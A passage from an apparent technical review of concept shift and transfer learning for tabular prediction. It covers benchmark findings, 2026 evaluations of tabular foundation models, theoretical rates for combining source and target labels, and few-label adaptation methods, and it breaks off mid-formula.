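Gardner and colleagues and Liu and colleagues seem to disagree about "accuracy on the line", the linear trend between source and target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found the trend, with a correlation of 0.81, but they pooled all 15 tasks. In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues looked at each source-target pair separately. Suppose ten models score about 90% on an easy task and about 60% on a hard one, and their ranking within each task changes at random between source and target. The pooled correlation would be close to 1 because the easy task would still be easier on the target data, but source accuracy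 would be useless for choosing among the ten models. Both findings can be correct, but the WhyShift finding is the one that matters to a developer with a single task.

The benchmarks also differ in which factors account for the losses. In TableShift, the loss was larger on tasks where the label frequencies had changed more. Source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together accounted for 99% of the variation in target accuracy. But all the models on a task share the same change in label frequencies, so the result is based on only 15 separate values of that change, and a few tasks with very large losses could account for much of the fit.

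A change in P(y) doesn't rule out concept shift, because P(y) can change when the inputs change, when the rule linking inputs to labels changes, or when the labels themselves become more or less common. Puerto Rico would appear as a large change in label frequencies in TableShift and as a large concept shift in WhyShift. Gardner and colleagues say that almost all real shifts mix the different kinds and that they did not aim to separate them. They found that methods designed for changing label frequencies failed to close the gap, but those methods had no information about the target, so they couldn't rescale to its actual label frequencies.

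The choice of shifts explains much of the rest. Both benchmarks predict income from census data, but the loss is 1.25 points in TableShift and 10.3 in WhyShift. TableShift trains on several regions together, while WhyShift trains on one state and, for its main example, tests on a territory with a very different economy. For public insurance, TableShift trains on people without a disability and tests on people with one, and the loss is 14.5 points. If disability status is one of the model's inputs, every input in the target is missing from the source, so the source has no rule for those inputs to compare with the target's. If disability status is not an input, the same split looks like a concept shift.

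Liu and colleagues chose places and years because they thought older benchmarks contained too little concept shift. To show this, they trained models on the largest demographic group in each of five common datasets and tested them on the smallest, for instance training on white men and testing on non-white women. They computed the relative regret, which is the target error of the old model divided by the lowest target error of any model of the same type, minus 1. The relative regret was small in all five datasets. At the clinic, it would be zero after the screening and 40/20 − 1 = 100% after the narrower definition. But it would also be zero after the university opened, even though the rule had changed.

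### Do images and text suffer less?

Liu and colleagues argue that strong concept shift occurs mainly in tabular data. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything needed to label it "dog", whether it was taken in Bogotá or New York. But a row of census data leaves out most of what determines a person's income, and those missing factors can differ between places. They make an exception for images and text with very noisy labels.

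Later work from an overlapping line of research supports the tabular half of this claim. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* covers 7,650 source-target pairs from the three survey tasks, which is exactly the number of possible ordered pairs of 51 places across three tasks. Concept shift was again more common than covariate shift, this time in pairs that were not hand-picked. The paper says covariate shift is more dominant in image data, but the 7,650 pairs contain no images, so they aren't evidence for that half.

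*OoD Bench* (2022) divides shifts in image datasets into diversity shift, where new kinds of features appear, and correlation shift, where features remain but their link with the label changes. Both occur in the benchmarks, and most of the methods tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two. Correlation shift isn't always concept shift when the input is the full image. If cows stand on grass in the source data and on sand in the target data, the correct label for a picture of a cow stays the same. But for a model that has learned to rely on grass, the link between its input features and the label has changed, much as it had for DANN on the satellite images.

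The argument also depends on the label being visible in the image, so it fails when the label is a later event, such as whether a patient with a given scan survives. It is weaker still for text. Hospital discharge notes contain plenty of information, but their disease codes changed with the classification system. A safer claim is that concept shift is less likely when the inputs fully determine the label and the label's definition doesn't change. Many image benchmarks meet both conditions, but many uses of images and text don't.

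### Tabular foundation models in 2026

Neither benchmark originally included tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which have since overtaken XGBoost on many small datasets. Three evaluations from 2026 test these models outside their training distribution and measure the size of the loss, but don't divide it between covariate shift and concept shift.

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces the broadest benchmark, BeyondArena. Its curators examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. They compared three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight older methods, splitting each dataset at random, by time or by group, depending on the application. A grouped split puts all the data from one hospital, customer or country on the same side. The foundation models led on small datasets and random splits and remained competitive on splits by time with up to 100,000 training rows. On grouped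 splits, tree-based methods and conventional neural networks did better.

Grouped splits are the closest of the three to sending a model to a new hospital, so this is a real weakness. Shift alone may not explain it, because the older methods were tuned and ensembled on the user's data, while the foundation models predicted without any fitting. The foundation models also trailed on very large datasets, but partly because the researchers didn't run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT above 100,000 rows and gave them the score of an untuned random forest instead.

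*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models without fine-tuning on three TableShift tasks: voting (37,548 training rows), lead in children's blood (11,807) and repayment of home equity loans (2,220). Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The gap in ROC-AUC between source and target data ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. As in TableShift, models that did better on the source data also tended to do better on the target data.

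These small gaps can accompany large losses in accuracy, because a pure prior probability shift doesn't change ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC compares the scores of positive cases with those of negative cases, regardless of how common each is. At the clinic, it is 0.85 both before and after the outbreak ends, although by then the model does worse than calling everybody healthy. The loan task in TableShift shows the effect. Standard models lost 22.6 points of accuracy on it, against 5.1 on the lead task, even though the lead task had the larger ROC-AUC gap. A lender that used these models to approve or refuse loans at a fixed cutoff could lose much more than the ROC-AUC gaps suggest.

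Loza and colleagues conclude that pre-training on real data instead of simulated data doesn't make a model more robust. The average gaps were 0.019 for models they class as pre-trained on real data, 0.012 for those trained on simulated data and 0.015 for Mitra, the one model with a mixed source. But they put Google's TabFM in the first group even though they describe its training data as simulated, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against their conclusion. The study also has no XGBoost baseline.

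*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) directly compares models' accuracy in the state where they were trained (Arizona, Massachusetts or Michigan) with their accuracy in one of the other two. The table averages the results over the three states and shows accuracy for the worst-served group in separate columns.

| Model | Same state | Another state | Worst group, same state | Worst group, another state |
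|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 79.6% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| XGBoost | 79.1% | 78.2% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| CatBoost | 78.9% | 78.0% | 65.4% | 64.1% |
| Neural network | 77.9% | 77.2% | 63.7% | 62.6% |

TabICL's lead over XGBoost shrinks from 0.5 points in the state where the models were trained to 0.1 in another state. All four models lose only about a point on average when tested in another state, much less than the California-trained model lost in Puerto Rico. The group they predict worst is 13 to 15 points below the average in both settings, so for people in that group, the change of state matters far less than the gap that already existed in the training state.

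## Many source labels and few target labels: what theory says can be gained

When the rule linking inputs to labels has changed, a developer needs labels from the target but can often get only a few. In the WhyShift experiment, Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to a large training set from California. Transfer learning uses data from one distribution to improve predictions on another. In its supervised form, the developer has n_P labelled examples from the source and n_Q, usually far fewer, from the target.

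Someone with many source labels and few target labels could train on the source alone and accept errors from the change in distribution, or train on the target alone and accept errors from having little data. Statisticians have worked out how much combining the two datasets can improve on using either alone, but their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the change.

### Estimating an average from two samples

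Suppose the clinic wants to estimate the average level of a blood marker among its current patients, a simpler problem than classification. It has 10,000 old measurements and 100 new ones, all independent with variance 1, but the average among the old patients differs from the current average by an unknown amount Δ. The mean of the new measurements has an expected squared error of 1/100 = 0.01. The mean of the old measurements has an expected squared error of 1/10,000 + Δ², because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

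If the clinic gives the old mean a weight of w and the new mean 1 − w, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²/n_Q + w²(1/n_P + Δ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

w = (1/n_Q) / (1/n_Q + 1/n_P + Δ²),

and the error at that weight is

1 / [n_Q + 1/(1/n_P + Δ²)].

The old measurements together therefore count as 1/(1/n_P + Δ²) new ones. If Δ = 0.05, the 10,000 old measurements are worth about 385 new ones and get 79% of the weight. If Δ = 0.5, they are worth about 4 and get 4% of the weight. More old measurements would hardly help, because their total worth can't exceed 1/Δ², which is 400 in the first case and 4 in the second.

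| Expected squared error | Δ = 0.05 | Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New measurements only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Old measurements only | 0.0026 | 0.2501 |
| All measurements weighted equally | 0.0025 | 0.245 |
| Best weight | 0.0021 | 0.0096 |

Pooling, which weights all measurements equally, works well for the small bias. For the large one, its error is almost 25 times as high as the error from using the new measurements alone. This is called negative transfer, when using source data gives a worse result on the target than ignoring them.

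Pooling becomes harmful once Δ exceeds about 0.1, the standard error of the new mean. The clinic would easily notice a bias of 0.5 by comparing the two means, but it could hardly tell 0.05 from 0.2. If it chose the best weight for a bias of 0.05 and the true bias was 0.2, its mean squared error would be 0.026, more than double that from the new measurements alone. The best weight depends on the bias, which a small target sample can measure only roughly, and the same problem arises with classifiers.

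### Weighting the errors of a classifier

The paper in which Ben-David and colleagues proved the bound R_P(h) + D + λ also covers training on both samples. The developer picks the classifier h that minimises α times its average error on the target sample plus 1 − α times its average error on the source sample. Without constants and logarithms, their bound is

R_Q(h) ≤ R* + 2√[V(α²/n_Q + (1 − α)²/n_P)] + 2(1 − α)A,

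where R* is the lowest target error in the class and V is the VC dimension. A is the total divergence, D + λ, plus an allowance for estimating D from samples. The square root covers random error, and the last term covers bias.

The source should get no weight once the number of target labels, n_Q, reaches V/A². When all the weight is on the target, moving a little to the source raises the bias term at a rate of 2A and lowers the random term at a rate of 2√(V/n_Q), so it helps only if √(V/n_Q) is greater than A. In an example with V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 target labels. The paper also describes a second threshold, below which a small source sample should get no weight, but the paper's formula always gives the source some weight when n_Q is below V/A².

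With unlimited source data, the formula puts all the weight on the source below 3,130 target labels and none above. In the averaging example, with unlimited old measurements and Δ = 0.05, the new ones would still get 20% of the weight, and the weight on the old ones never drops to exactly zero, however many new ones there are. This is because squared error contains Δ², so a tiny weight on biased data adds almost nothing to the error, whereas the bound contains A itself.

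The threshold can be badly wrong. Suppose nothing has changed at the clinic, so D is zero, but λ is 0.30, all of it unavoidable error. The classifiers that use a single yes-or-no test have a VC dimension of 2, so the formula would discard all the old diagnoses after 2/0.30² ≈ 22 new ones, although the old diagnoses are exactly as informative as the new. Ben-David and colleagues also admit that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ wouldn't need the source. They took λ to be negligible in their tests on product reviews, where the weight that minimised a simplified bound also gave a low error.

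### Posterior drift with a shared best decision

In the averaging example, bias limits how much the source data can help. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, remove this limit by making a strong assumption. They study posterior drift, in which the inputs have much the same distribution in source and target but P(y|x) differs, and they assume that at every input the same label is more probable in both source and target.

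Call the distance between P(y=1|x) and ½ the signal at x. Cai and Wei require

source signal ≥ C · (target signal)^g

for some positive constant C. They call g the relative signal exponent, and a larger g allows a weaker source. With C = 1 and g = 2, an input whose label is 1 with probability 0.6 in the target may have a probability of only 0.51 in the source. Finding out which side of ½ a probability lies on takes roughly 1/signal² labels, so about 100 target labels or 10,000 source labels would settle the matter at that input.

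The source can also have the stronger signal. After the university opened near the clinic, P(ill|positive) fell from 0.80 to 0.60, so the signal, its distance from 0.5, fell from 0.3 to 0.1. For deciding what to predict after a positive test, each old diagnosis is worth about (0.3/0.1)² = 9 new ones. The old diagnoses would still mislead a doctor who needs the probability itself. The narrower definition of the disease violates the assumption because it lowers P(ill|positive) to 0.30, which is below 0.5, so the old diagnoses are strong evidence for the wrong decision.

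Cai and Wei derive the minimax rate, which is the best guarantee any method can give for the worst pair of distributions that meet the assumptions. For the excess error (the target error minus the error of the Bayes classifier), it is of the order

[n_P^((2b+d)/(2gb+d)) + n_Q]^(−b(1+a)/(2b+d)).

The number of input variables is d. The smoothness b, at most 1, limits how abruptly the target's P(y=1|x) can change with x, and a is larger when fewer inputs have a probability near ½. The first term in the brackets is the effective source size, the number of target labels that the source labels are worth. With b = 1, d = 2 and g = 2, the exponent is 4/6, and 10,000 source labels are worth about 10,000^(2/3) ≈ 464 target labels.

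| Relative signal exponent g | Worth of 10,000 source labels (b = 1, d = 2) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 215,000 target labels |
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 100 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the rate leaves out constants. More importantly, the effective size keeps growing as source labels are added, so the excess error goes to zero even with no target labels. When g = 2, a million source labels would be worth 10,000 target labels. With ten inputs instead of two, the original 10,000 source labels would be worth about 2,700 target labels, but each label would be less useful. If a = 1, halving the error would take about 64 times as much data with ten inputs, compared with 4 times with two.

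Cai and Wei reach this rate with a nearest-neighbour method that averages the labels of nearby source and target examples, weighting the two groups differently. The right weights depend on b and g, which are unknown in practice. A second version works without knowing b and g by adding neighbours of a new input one at a time until their labels favour one class strongly enough. This weakens the guarantee only by a logarithmic factor, but the published stopping rule is very strict. With two input variables and 10,100 examples in total, the method would need 185 neighbours before stopping, even if they all had the same label.

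### The transfer exponent

Cai and Wei compare P(y|x) at every input. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare only the errors of the classifiers that the developer might choose. Let E_P(h) and E_Q(h) be a classifier's excess errors on source and target, now measured against the best classifier in a chosen class. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C gives

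C · E_P(h) ≥ E_Q(h)^ρ for every classifier h in the class.

In other words, a classifier that is nearly the best on the source must also be nearly the best on the target. If C = 1, an excess error of 1% on the source guarantees an excess error on the target of at most 1% when ρ = 1 and at most 10% when ρ = 2.

An exponent of 2 can arise when the source has few cases near the decision boundary. Suppose the correct rule is a cutoff on a blood marker, target patients are spread evenly around the cutoff, and the density of source patients falls linearly to zero as the marker approaches the cutoff from above. If the cutoff is then set too high by t, the share of patients misclassified is proportional to t in the target but to t² in the source. Transfer from target to source is easier, with an exponent of 1. Symmetric distances, including the D of Ben-David and colleagues, can't capture this difference.

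The exponent can also be 1 when source and target have no inputs in common. For instance, the target may contain the same measurements in different units, which leaves a straight boundary through the origin unchanged. Importance weights don't exist in this case, but a boundary learned on the source still works well on the target.

If the labels are equally noisy in source and target, n_P source labels help about as much as n_P^(1/ρ) target labels, so with ρ = 2 the 10,000 old labels help about as much as 100 target labels. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent in the same way and adds that ρ can be below 1, for example when more source inputs lie near the decision boundary. Source labels are then more useful than target labels.

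Hanneke and Kpotufe's most surprising result is that a developer can reach the best possible rate by training on only one of the two samples. This is consistent with the averaging example, where the best combination had an error of 0.0021 and the better single sample 0.0026, because the rate leaves out constant factors. In that example, the better single sample never has more than twice the error of the best combination.

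The developer still has to decide which sample to use. Comparing the two classifiers on held-out target data leaves an uncertainty of about 1/√n_Q, which can be much larger than the error of a classifier trained on a large source sample. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead consider the classifiers whose error on the target sample is close enough to the lowest that chance could explain the difference, and choose the one with the lowest source error. With enough new diagnoses at the clinic, the target sample would rule out the old model under the narrower definition, because calling everybody healthy gives a much lower error.

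They also consider what labels cost. To get within 1 percentage point of the best classifier in a class with a VC dimension of 10, with noise-free labels and ρ = 2, a developer needs on the order of 1,000 target labels or 100,000 source labels. Using source labels is then cheaper only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a target label. Since ρ is unknown, they propose spending equal amounts on both kinds of label, doubling the amount each round and stopping as soon as either sample is good enough. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, this costs no more than the cheaper option. The procedure needs plenty of unlabelled target inputs and assumes that source and target share the same best classifier.

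The finding that one sample is enough describes the worst pair of distributions with a given exponent. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) divides pairs into two regimes. In the weak regime, one sample alone still determines the rate. In the strong regime, the samples contain complementary information, and combining them gives much faster rates. For example, if only one of a rule's 100 coefficients had changed, a learner could not find the new value from any amount of source data, and would have to estimate all 100 from target data alone. With both samples, the learner would need the target data to estimate only the coefficient that changed.

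### When source and target favour different decisions

Concept shift is most harmful when it changes the best decision, because more source data then only bring the classifier closer to a rule that is wrong for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe's guarantee for source data has an extra term in this case, the excess target error of the best source classifier. Under the narrower definition of the disease, that term is 20 percentage points, so the old diagnoses are useful only until there are enough new ones to guarantee a lower excess error.

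Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, show how pooling goes wrong at a particular input. They define a distribution's local vote as the frequency of the input multiplied by the margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. For a positive test at the clinic, the vote for "ill" is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 in the old data and 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.2 in the new. If the old data get a total weight of u, the combined vote is

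0.3u − 0.2(1 − u) = 0.5u − 0.2,

so a model trained on the mixture will predict "ill" whenever u is above 0.4.

Pooling 10,000 old diagnoses with 100 new ones gives the old data 99% of the weight. The pooled model would keep making the old mistake until the clinic had more than 15,000 new diagnoses. But a model trained on only the 100 new diagnoses would almost always learn the right rule, because about 70% of the positives among them would be healthy.

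A source can also do damage without reversing any decision. In an example by Chen and Feng, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the target margin is x/4, and source and target get equal weight. The loss is the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise in place of the error rate. A source with a margin of 3x/4 gives the mixture a margin of x/2, twice the target's, while a source with a margin of −x/8 gives it a margin of x/16, a quarter of the target's. Both mixtures favour the right label everywhere, but a mistake adds twice as much excess loss on the first mixture as on the target, and only a quarter as much on the second. An excess loss of 0.05 on the mixture therefore means 0.025 on the target with the first source and 0.20 with the second. If training on the target alone would guarantee an excess loss of 0.10, only the first source is worth using.

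One remedy is to use the source only where the target data don't clearly favor either label. Fan and colleagues do this with a rule called Transfer Around Boundary (TAB). It estimates P(y=1|x) from the target data and predicts the more likely label if the estimate is at least a threshold τ away from ½. Otherwise, it uses the source classifier's prediction.

With 100 new patients at the clinic, half of them positive, and τ = 0.1, TAB would follow the new data about 95% of the time if P(ill|positive) had dropped to 0.30. If it had dropped to 0.45, TAB would usually follow the old model and wrongly predict "ill" for positive patients. That mistake adds 0.5 × |0.9 − 1| = 5 percentage points to the error, because positive patients are almost equally likely to be ill or healthy. A wrong source therefore adds little error where TAB relies on it.

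Fan and colleagues measure the remaining damage by the ambiguity level. This adds up the target signal over inputs near the boundary where the source signal is too weak or points the wrong way. If P(y=1|x) differs by at most Δ between source and target at every input, the best achievable excess error is, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of

n_P^(−b(1+a)/(2b+d)) + Δ^(1+a) and n_Q^(−b(1+a)/(2b+d)).

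With b = 1, a = 1 and d = 2, the target term is 0.1 for 100 labels. The source term for 10,000 labels is 0.01 + Δ², which is 0.02 if Δ = 0.1 and 0.26 if Δ = 0.5. The value of source data is again limited, because the best decision may now differ between the two distributions.

For linear boundaries, Chen and Feng arrive at almost the same formula as in the averaging example. They split the source's coefficients into a part of strength s in the same direction as the target's and a part of size τ at right angles to it, the tilt (unrelated to the τ in TAB). When s is positive, the best achievable excess error is of the order

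1 / [n_Q + s²/(1/n_P + τ²)].

If s = 1, this is the earlier result with the tilt in place of the bias. For a tilt of 0.05, the 10,000 source labels are again worth about 385 target labels, up to constants, and adding more source labels cannot raise that number above 400.

Chen and Feng come within a logarithmic factor of this rate without knowing s or τ. They fit one model with the help of the source data and check its decisions against a rough boundary estimated from separate target data. If the model disagrees with that estimate anywhere except close to the boundary, they use a model trained only on target data instead. Even a completely misleading source worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor, provided the target has the assumed linear boundary. However, they have no efficient way to carry out the exact check, and their simulations use ordinary cross-validation instead.

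They also prove that when the source labels are systematically reversed, flipping them can give an exponentially smaller worst-case error than reweighting with any non-negative weights, for their type of model. This matters little in practice, because the gap arises only when every label in both samples is the wrong one for the target. With 50 target and 100 source labels, the chance of that is below 1 in 10³¹.

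Flipping labels is an extreme example of correcting the source rule. Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, assume that the target's boundary is a transformed version of the source's, apart from a small discrepancy. The user must specify the type of transformation, such as a shift or a rotation, but not its size. Wang and Ning learn the boundary from the source data and use half of the target data to estimate the transformation. If a complicated boundary based on dozens of measurements has moved in one direction, the target data need to determine only one number. To protect against negative transfer, they also train a model on that half alone, then use the other half to choose among the transformed source model, the original source model and the target-only model.

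### The cost of not knowing which source is biased

A clinic might have old data from several hospitals without knowing which hospitals' patients resemble its current ones. In *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Chakraborty and Maity (2026) study how much this lack of knowledge increases error. They use the worst-case ratio between the squared error of the best method that doesn't know the sources' biases and that of an oracle that knows an upper limit on each bias.

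With one source, the error increases by at most a logarithmic factor. If the source's average clearly differs from the target's, the clinic can drop the source. Otherwise, the bias can't be much larger than the target's standard error, so keeping the source does at most moderately more harm than dropping it.

The problem is harder with two sources. Suppose two hospitals have 10,000 measurements each, one unbiased and the other off by 0.1, and the clinic has 100. The hospitals clearly differ, since the standard error of their difference is only 0.014. But the clinic's own average has a standard error of 0.1, so it can't reliably show which hospital is unbiased. Averaging the two hospitals gives a squared error of about 0.05² = 0.0025, which is about a quarter of the error from using the clinic's data alone but about 26 times the oracle's 0.0001.

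For a fixed number of sources (at least two) with n observations each, Chakraborty and Maity find that squared error exceeds the oracle's by a factor on the order of n/(d·n_Q) once that ratio exceeds 1, where d is the number of parameters to estimate. In the hospital example, d is 1, so the factor is on the order of 100. With 100 parameters, the gap would disappear. Because errors add up over the parameters, the oracle's own squared error would be about 0.01, and choosing between the two hospitals would matter much less.

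They contrast this with earlier results, including Cai and Wei's, in which adapting to a few sources worsens the error rate by only logarithmic factors. One likely reason is that Cai and Wei's sources may be weak but can't favour the wrong decision. Extra knowledge can also reduce the loss, such as knowing which sources are closest to the target, that the sources fall into a few similar groups, or that any bad source is far enough off to detect. In the hospital example, a bias of 0.5 instead of 0.1 would be five standard errors and easy to spot.

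### Which assumptions a user can check

Cai and Wei's analysis requires the source and target inputs to be similar, which unlabelled data are enough to check. Its most important assumption, that source and target share the same best decision, is harder to test. Target labels can refute it where the target probability is far from ½. If P(ill|positive) has fallen to 0.30, about 21 diagnosed positives put the estimate two standard errors below ½, but if it has fallen to 0.48, the clinic would need about 2,500. No realistic target sample can confirm the assumption at every input, though mistakes where the probability is close to ½ raise the error rate only slightly.

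A developer has no practical way to measure g, ρ or the smoothness from a small target sample. The adaptive methods work without these values, but without them she can't calculate how much her source labels help. Fan and colleagues call the assumptions of earlier work "often untestable", but their own ambiguity level has the same problem, because it depends on the target probabilities near the boundary, which are the hardest to estimate.

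A user can compare the source-assisted model with a target-only model on held-out target labels without relying on any of these assumptions. The precision of this comparison depends on how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on 20% of cases, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 50 held-out labels and 2 points with 500. Fifty labels would therefore be enough to detect the 20-point loss from keeping the clinic's old model under the narrower definition, but not a 5-point loss.

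## Adapting with a few target labels: methods and experiments

The theory describes what the best method can achieve under a known kind of shift, but a developer with a few dozen or a few hundred target labels has to pick a method without knowing the kind of shift. She can choose among models she already has, correct one model's probabilities, retrain some or all of its weights, or combine the new labels with the old data. Methods that can change more of the old model generally need more labels.

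### Choosing a model and correcting its probabilities

The simplest option is to score several source-trained models on the target labels and keep the best. This helps only if one of the candidates already suits the target. Under the clinic's narrower definition of the disease, calling everybody healthy beats the old model. With 32 new diagnoses, 16 of them for patients who test positive, the clinic would pick the better rule about 95% of the time. If P(ill|positive) had fallen only to 0.45, that figure would be about 65%.

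Smaller gains take many more labels to detect. If two models disagree on 20% of cases, a 10-point difference in their error rates reaches two standard errors after 76 labels, but a 2-point difference does so only after about 2,000.

Comparing many models on few labels also makes the winner look more accurate than it is. Suppose 96 models are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes. On 32 labels, the best of them would typically get 30 or 31 right. The developer needs fresh labels to measure her chosen model's accuracy.

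A second option is to keep the model and recalibrate it, which means adjusting its probabilities to match the target. A common way is to fit two numbers, a and b, in

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = a + b · ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the old probability and p′ the new one. With b fixed at 1 and only two labels, this is the same correction as for prior probability shift. When the clinic's outbreak ended, a was about −2, which takes 0.80 down to 0.35. Moving the decision threshold has the same effect on decisions but leaves the probabilities wrong.

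Estimating a alone takes few labels. With n labels, its standard error is roughly 1/√(nv), where v is the average of p′(1 − p′). If v = 0.2, a prediction near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points after 50 labels and 2.5 points after 500. But recalibration can't separate cases that the original model scored the same. If the model gives two equally large groups of patients a risk of 70%, and the true risks are now 90% and 30%, the recalibrated model will give both groups 60%.

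### Fine-tuning on 32 labels

To treat those two groups differently, the developer can fine-tune the model, that is, continue training it on target examples. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with very few labels. They used 7,650 source-target pairs, 2,550 for each of the three census tasks from WhyShift (income, moving house and public insurance), and compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations.

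They thought a language model might make up for variables the census doesn't record. They wrote each row as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and added the state's name and a description of the task. The language model e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct turned this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. They trained a neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source rows, then fine-tuned it on 32 labelled target rows. They kept the language model fixed. The neural network has more than 4 million weights, which is small compared with the language model.

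They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores. Since no method won everywhere, they also counted clear wins. A method's "fraction best" is the share of pairs it wins, counting only pairs in which the best method leads the second-best by more than 1 point. Suppose a method wins by 2 points on 17 of 100 pairs, a rival wins by 2 points on 3, and the rest are nearly tied. The method's fraction best is 17/20 = 85%, even though the choice of method hardly matters on 80 of the pairs.

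| Task | Fraction best, no fine-tuning | Fraction best, 32 labels for fine-tuning | Embeddings against ordinary inputs, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% | +2.4 points |
| Moved house | 78% | 86% | +9.9 points |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% | worse |

The last column compares neural networks on the 500 pairs with the largest concept shift, as measured by DISDE. The embeddings were useful without fine-tuning on the first two tasks but not on public insurance, where fine-tuning raised macro F1 by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the worst 500. The average gain over the other 2,050 pairs must have been only about 0.2 points. On the worst 500, fine-tuning took the network from about 3 points behind XGBoost to 2.2 points ahead.

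So 32 target labels can help a lot when the rule has changed a lot, but otherwise they do almost nothing. A developer can't easily tell in advance which case applies, because Zeng and colleagues ranked the pairs using far more target labels than she would have. The 7,650 pairs are also not independent, since each task involves only 51 places.

The researchers used target labels to choose XGBoost's settings but not to recalibrate it or move its threshold, which would have been an obvious comparison. If some of the measured concept shift is again a change in label frequencies, fine-tuning may have helped partly by teaching the network the new frequencies. A one-parameter correction might have recovered some of the same 5.4 points.

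Zeng and colleagues got similar results from updating the whole network and from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the old weights and learns a small correction to each layer. They also tried adding a second embedding with background on the state, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4. A variant called prefix tuning, which updates only that embedding, was several points worse on public insurance.

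With fine-tuning, the Wikipedia background text added 1.4 points on public insurance, but it lowered scores on the moving task. Mixed results aren't surprising, because every training row came from the same state and had the same background embedding, so the network couldn't learn how differences in the text should change its predictions.

### Dividing labels between fitting and validation

The figures in the table understate how many target labels the methods used. Zeng and colleagues used 32 target labels to choose settings such as the learning rate (validation), even for the version without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version used those 32 for validation and another 32 for training. The rise from 45% to 56% therefore corresponds to an increase from 32 target labels to 64.

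In a fairer comparison, both versions had 64 labels. One used all of them for validation, and the other used 32 for validation and 32 for fine-tuning. On the worst 500 pairs, fine-tuning on half the labels was clearly better than using them all for validation when predicting public insurance and moving house, but only slightly better for income. The researchers didn't look for the best split.

Their validation sets were also balanced, with 16 examples of each label, which can be expensive to arrange. In Puerto Rico, where about one person in ten earns at least $50,000, a developer would have to label about 150 random people to find 16 high earners. A balanced set also doesn't show the target's label frequencies, which the developer would need to set a threshold.

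### Combining old and new rows

Instead of fine-tuning, the developer can pool the two samples and give the target examples more weight. This can correct for the same kinds of change as retraining on the target alone, with less random error if the old rule is still roughly right. But the weight may have to be very large. In the earlier pooling example, each of the clinic's 100 new diagnoses would have to count for more than 150 old ones to correct the model. Choosing the weight also uses up labels.

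Tabular foundation models are another way to combine the samples. These models take a set of labelled rows, called the context, as input, and the developer can include her target examples in it, with or without source rows. Lin and Li (2026), in *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation*, developed a method for choosing which source rows to include and tested it with TabPFN-2.5.

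Their method first fits a model f to half of the target labels. It then replaces each source label with an average ȳ of the labels of nearby source rows, which reduces noise. The cost of using source row i to help predict test case j is

‖x_j − x_i‖² + λ · [ȳ_i − f(x_i)]².

The first term favours source rows that resemble the test case, and the second penalises rows whose labels conflict with the target model. The method adds source rows one at a time, each time choosing the row that lowers the overall objective most, up to a limit of 500 or 1,000. TabPFN predicts from the chosen rows, and a second run uses the target labels to predict and correct the errors of the first. The second run is a flexible kind of recalibration because its correction can vary by input.

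The simulations had 150 target labels and 20,000 source rows. In the "mixed" cases, half the source rows followed a rule close to the target's and the other half a rather different one. The table gives results for a limit of 1,000 source rows. The regression rows show mean squared error.

| Simulation | Target labels only | With random source rows | With chosen source rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, one source rule | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
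| Regression, mixed source | 0.98 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Classification, mixed source | 26.5% wrong | 16.1% wrong | 13.9% wrong |

In the second row, random source rows caused negative transfer, and choosing rows prevented it. When all source rows followed one rule, random rows with smoothed labels did at least as well as chosen rows.

The classification result is less informative about concept shift. The target's log-odds were 0.75 times those of the better half of the source, so the two had the same best label at every input. Lin and Li's method also beat a nearest-neighbour version of TabPFN. That version had only 300 source rows per prediction and no target labels, which probably explains more of the gap than the reason Lin and Li give, their method's handling of misleading rows that overlap with useful ones. The inputs of the two halves hardly overlap in this simulation, and a simple rule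 could tell them apart with less than 1% error.

On real data with 100 target labels, their method predicted house prices with the lowest error in all four types of Californian district. It was also among the best at predicting diabetes in most of the six groups defined by age and sex. For young people, training on the target labels alone worked fairly well, and adding source rows selected only for similar inputs made the predictions slightly worse.

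As a safeguard, Lin and Li include the target-only model among the candidates and choose the best of them on the other half of the target labels. They prove that the chosen model's squared error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2B · √[ ln(2(M + 1)/δ) / 2n ],

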